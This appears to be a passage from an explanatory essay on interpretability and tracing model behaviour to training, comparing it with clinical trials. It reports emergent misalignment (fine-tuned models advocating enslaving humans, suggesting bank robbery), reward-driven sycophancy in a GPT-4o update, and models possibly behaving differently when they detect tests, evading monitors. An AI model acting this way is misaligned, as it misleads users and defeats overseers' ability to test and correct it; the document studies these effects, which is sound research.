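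The reversal appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster could observe, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The experiment therefore shows that a good sign can work against the behaviour it predicts, but not that most of the signs used in the forecast do.

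It also shows a weakness in ordinary ablation studies. On familiar strings, the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

In the study's second task, Li and colleagues analysed 79 larger networks that had learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" A head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences again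 helped predict which rule a network would follow, though less well, with a score of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, so they predicted the rule without causing or counteracting it.

Internal patterns that predict a network's behaviour resemble the markers doctors use to estimate a patient's risk, and both have to be learned from a population. Training all the bracket networks took about 25 hours on one high-end chip, but no company can train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model to find out which patterns go with which behaviour.

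### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Another approach needs only one network, because it predicts which of that network's answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested it, mainly on Llama 3 8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They reasoned that if the model normally solves a task by a known mechanism, an answer produced another way is more likely to be wrong.

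One of their tasks is the familiar one of completing a sentence about Mary and John. The mechanism passes on a signal for whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues first locate the directions in the activations that carry this signal, by searching for those where patching changes the answer as the hypothesis requires. Given a new sentence, they copy its signal into the model's runs on several sentences that it has already completed correctly. If the model answered the new sentence with the first name, each of the other runs should now end with the first name in its own sentence. The prediction is then

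score = runs that give the required name / all patched runs

If nine out of ten runs do so, the score is 0.9, and the model probably used the usual mechanism to answer the new sentence. A low score suggests that the model produced the answer in some other way.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two that ignore the mechanism. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the activations at the last word of the prompt. They tested all three on familiar inputs and on shifted inputs that left the task unchanged. In the price task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the shift changes the currency format, for example from dollars to lira. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

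| Inputs | Model's own confidence | Probe at last word | Checking the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, other currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best method for familiar prices, but it was close to chance after the currency changed. The method that checks the mechanism declined much less. Across five tasks and ten shifts, it was the best method in eight cases, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

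Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The method also requires someone to have already worked out the mechanism. For a broad exam with questions from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues could use only the steps involved in picking a multiple-choice option, and on familiar questions the model's own confidence predicted errors at least as well.

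The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Li and colleagues found good predictors that were not causes, but they were asking which rule a network had learned, and a by-product of learning the rule can reveal that. Huang and colleagues, who found that causal features predict best, asked whether a network was using its usual method on a particular input, which a by-product may not reveal.

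*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between predicting and causing in a model with three million weights, trained on arithmetic puzzles that require search and backtracking. The model's activations contained directions that showed whether its reasoning was on the right track, but steering along them did not reliably improve the reasoning.

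Predicting that a model will make an error can be useful even if nobody can correct the error. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that an operator can use the prediction to decide whether to give the user the model's answer or pass the question to another method. Doctors do something similar when they refer a patient whose tests suggest that the usual drug will fail.

### Larger models and harder problems

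Anthropic has hoped that interpretability could show whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use, as a kind of "test set for safety". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of work from 2024, gives two reasons for optimism. Some features from a sparse autoencoder trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to insecure code. Anthropic called these observations very preliminary. The refusal feature that Lee and colleagues cite is a counterexample, because it did not generalise even from chats to web pages.

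*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tested prediction on far harder tasks. Each task starts with a problem from a mathematical olympiad or similar contest that a model has solved. Entrants must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in a specified way, such as new names, rewording, typing errors or an irrelevant detail. Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that computes its answer from the starting numbers, so the organisers can generate many variants with known answers.

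Even trivial changes can have large effects. In examples the organisers chose, rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. Both models have since been superseded, and two examples do not show how often such failures occur.

In the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-weight model. A probe of its activations was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points, are too wide to say which method is better. Entrants may use any information, including the probabilities the model gives its words, so an entry could win without a hypothesis about the model's mechanism.

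### Carrying a trial result to new patients

Doctors face a distribution shift whenever a patient differs from the people in a drug's trials, and they can use a hypothesis about how the drug works to judge which differences are likely to matter.

The cancer drug cetuximab is a successful example. It blocks a receptor on the surface of tumour cells that sends a growth signal into the cell through a protein called KRAS. In about 40 per cent of advanced bowel cancers, a mutation keeps KRAS switched on, so blocking the receptor should make little difference. Researchers tested this in 2008 by sorting the patients of a completed trial by their tumours' KRAS gene. Without the mutation, typical survival was 9.5 months on the drug and 4.8 months without it. With the mutation, the drug gave no benefit. The mechanism had correctly predicted the patients for whom the trial's average result would not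 hold, much as Huang and colleagues' method picks out the inputs on which a network will fail.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a plausible mechanism can mislead. Doctors had expected that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. The trial's design favoured this hypothesis, because its organisers first gave patients the drugs openly and randomised only those whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

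The drugs affected the heartbeat as pharmacologists had predicted, but the hypothesis was wrong about how this would affect survival. The usual explanation is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signal, which can then circle back and set off a fatal rhythm in a heart with scars or a poor blood supply. This better understanding of the mechanism has made the drugs safer to use. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders but avoid it in people who have had a heart attack.

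The irregular beats and the sign-matching heads were both good predictors, but intervening on them had the opposite effect from the one predicted. Cardiologists learned this from patients' deaths, while Li and colleagues could learn it from networks that cost almost nothing. The network experiment also gave clearer evidence, because the heart drugs acted on more than the irregular beats, whereas Li and colleagues could ablate one head at a time and got the same pattern.

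A language model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. Patients in a drug trial also know they are being tested, but those on placebo know it equally well, so comparing the two groups allows for this. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a hypothesis about its behaviour can pass every test and still fail in ordinary use. Monitoring the model in use may not reveal the failure either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

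## Tracing a behaviour to its training, in experiments and in public incidents

Designers can test a hypothesis about how a system "reached its current state", as Scherer put it, by running its training again, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Such experiments can reveal causes that training opacity hides from anyone who only inspects the data and the weights.

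### Running the training again

The simplest experiment is to train a network twice, changing one thing, and compare the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this to find out where small language models had learned certain points of grammar. They trained one model on a collection of text and another on the same text without, for instance, any sentence containing a reflexive such as "himself". Then they checked whether each model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". With the two largest collections, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to about chance on three of the four points of grammar. The models trained on the full text must have learned those points mainly from the removed sentences.

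Facts were harder to trace. When the researchers removed the sentences that linked pairs such as Warsaw and Poland, a model trained on Wikipedia still got 17.3 per cent of the facts right, down from 20.5 per cent. Removing the material for one fact can also change the answer to a question about another, sometimes for the better. Without the sentences about Warsaw, the model no longer ranked it above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

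Two runs of the same recipe can also differ by chance, as the bracket networks did, so a careful comparison repeats each recipe from several random starting points. Sindlinger and colleagues had enough computing power for only one. Their experiments, including failed runs, still took 1,730 hours on graphics processors, and their largest model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. A commercial model may train on thousands of times as much text, so its makers cannot retrain it to test every hypothesis.

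Restarting from a checkpoint and repeating only part of the training takes less computation. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million weights on web text and four kinds of arithmetic lesson. They tested it on problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in the lessons. They continued the training several times from a checkpoint at which the model solved 17 of 200 such problems, leaving out a different kind of material each time. The table gives the average result of three runs.

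| Material left out | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Calculations written as computer code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 143.7 |
| A random selection of the same size | 148 |

Worked examples were clearly necessary, but they had the same layout as the test, so they may have taught the model the layout as well as the arithmetic. Leaving out web text raised the score by 15 problems, but this result is hard to interpret because the omission also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining material from 50 to 57 per cent.

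### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a network once for every example in its training data. Influence functions estimate the result instead. The quantity they estimate is how much the network's loss on a chosen answer would change if engineers removed one training example and trained again. If there are n examples, then

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

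Each g lists the slopes of the loss on that answer or example, one for each weight. H is a table of the loss's curvature, meaning how the slopes change as the weights change. H⁻¹ · g(example) divided by n estimates how far each weight would move if the example were missing, and multiplying by g(answer) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the answer. If a network had one weight, 100 training examples, slopes of 3 and 4 and a curvature of 2, removing the example would raise the loss on the answer by about 3 × 4 / 2 / 100 = 0.06.

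The formula is exact only for a tiny reduction in an example's importance, but engineers use it to predict the effect of removing the example completely. It also assumes that training stopped at the bottom of a valley, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which seldom happens with large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the usual fixes alter the quantity being estimated. H is also far too big to compute, since a network with a million weights has a table of a trillion entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. Even a perfect estimate of one example's effect would have limits, because if a training set contains fifty similar passages, removing any one of them may change nothing, although removing all fifty would.

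Researchers therefore usually check the estimates by removing random groups of training examples, retraining the model and comparing the predicted changes with the observed ones, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes. A score of 1 means that the predicted and observed changes fall in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Lee and colleagues tested a more exact method, which works backwards through the actual training steps. Over the whole training of a model with 86 million weights, the numbers grew so large that 44.7 per cent of the scores became unusable. When the researchers capped this growth, the scores' agreement with retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.99. Designers can thus trace the effect of recent training quite accurately, but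 the effect of something the network read early on is much harder to estimate.

Those accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the random start, batch size or training procedure changed, the ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the original, with correlations no higher than 0.09, but the same kinds of lesson mattered most each time. It is therefore safer to claim that a model learned something from worked examples than that it learned it from a particular page.

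Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item contained the relevant material. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. For reflexives, at most 30 per cent did, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35 per cent named both halves of the fact. Some of the misses were still reasonable, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn who "himself" refers to. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting language models' training data.

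### Flawed code and broad misconduct

The best-studied attempt to trace an unexpected behaviour to a model's training involves fine-tuning, a short further round of training on selected examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

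Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recall in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey does not show how many would have predicted the effect unprompted, but it suggests that knowing how fine-tuning works had not led specialists to expect it.

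The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. It did so 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on comparison data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear with secure code, or with insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because it shows that flawed code alone is not enough, and that the setting in which the model learned to write it mattered.

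Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then tested a wider range of training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either good or bad answers to them. Only the bad answers produced broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad.

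These experiments establish cause in the same way as a randomised trial. The models started out identical and were trained on matched material, so the bad answers must have caused the difference in behaviour. The experiments do not show why bad answers about cars lead to advice about bank robbery, just as a successful trial of amitriptyline does not show how the drug works.

### Rival explanations

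One hypothesis is that the fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusal behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found some evidence for erosion, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). They concede that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

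Wang and colleagues proposed instead that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the unpleasant ones, because imitating them makes the bad advice more likely, and the model would then adopt their other behaviour too. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. They steered the model along the 1,000 most promising features and found ten with a strong effect. One, which they called the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

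The feature also gave early warning, becoming markedly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this on four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent for matched good advice. Steering along randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misalignment, but steering along one chosen feature in Google's Gemma 3 raised the rate to 62 per cent. Only a fifth of the features that looked relevant from their descriptions had such an effect. In two of the models, the features that best caused misalignment failed to reverse it consistently, which weakens the case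 that fine-tuning works through them.

If these characters come from the original training text, that text should contain them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They then fine-tuned models on these pages. The human-written pages raised misalignment to at most 4.58 per cent, and at that level about a third of the answers made no sense. Conversations that another language model wrote from the same pages raised it to 10.42 per cent, and the answers stayed coherent. With conversations based on random pages, it was 3.96 per cent. Both the subject matter and the form of the training text therefore matter.

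The researchers did not have the original training text of these models, so they used web pages as a stand-in. They could not afford to remove such pages before the main training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment of that kind, in which researchers prepared the original training data in four ways. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

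Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each test question and the fine-tuning examples. Questions closer to the examples got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. A model that was only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. The hypothesis does well on the standard of predicting new cases, because the distances can be measured before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that earlier activations could predict later misalignment.

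The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the effect fell by about half on average. They also tested a direction that others had linked to misalignment, using a version taken from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model became worse. This is evidence against a single direction shared by all such models, but not against several characters that different data bring out. Distance predicts where bad conduct will appear, but does not explain why the model generalises from bad advice to malice rather than to incompetence.

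Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. They fine-tuned 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Their checkpoints showed that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Vetter and colleagues found strong effects in much smaller models, but they trained them on advice instead of code, so the effect of size probably depends on the data.

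Some findings may also be artefacts of the data. Wang and colleagues reported that 35 further training steps on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly rapid recovery in another model, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They did not repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment, which may not have the same fault.

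Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the dispute remains unsettled because supporters of the competing explanations, which make different predictions, have tested them on different models, data and training procedures. They offer a common test with eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, 12 of which have matched harmless controls. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so researchers may have been treating several effects as one.

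### The flattering update

Explanations of public incidents usually rest on less evidence than experiments provide. They resemble the reports of side effects that doctors and patients send to drug regulators. Doctors and patients notice that something went wrong in ordinary use, where there is no comparison group, and suggest a cause for others to test.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, within days of releasing it. The company first attributed the behaviour to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

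OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a more specific hypothesis. Part of ChatGPT's training is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users may also prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further towards flattery.

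The hypothesis is plausible and testable, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published no experiment that isolated the cause. Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, as when a rash clears up after a patient stops taking a drug, but not which part caused the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the company suspected a combined effect. Training a version with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes would have shown which changes mattered and whether they had to occur together. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the flattery in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

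Before release, the update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the reward suspected of causing the sycophancy.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI investigated a less serious habit far more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

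The first clue was a personality setting called Nerdy, which instructed the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The instruction alone might have caused this, so OpenAI examined the reward signals used in training by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers with creatures.

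This did not explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the others. It said the habit could also reinforce itself, because the company reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

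OpenAI published far more evidence here than for the sycophantic update, and several kinds of that evidence agree. OpenAI could also count every response, whereas a drug regulator knows how many people reported a side effect but often not how many took the drug without having one. The report lacks a comparison with a model trained in the same way but without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. Outsiders cannot run that test because they have neither the training data nor the reward signals.

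OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if the habit had spread through reused answers. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins.
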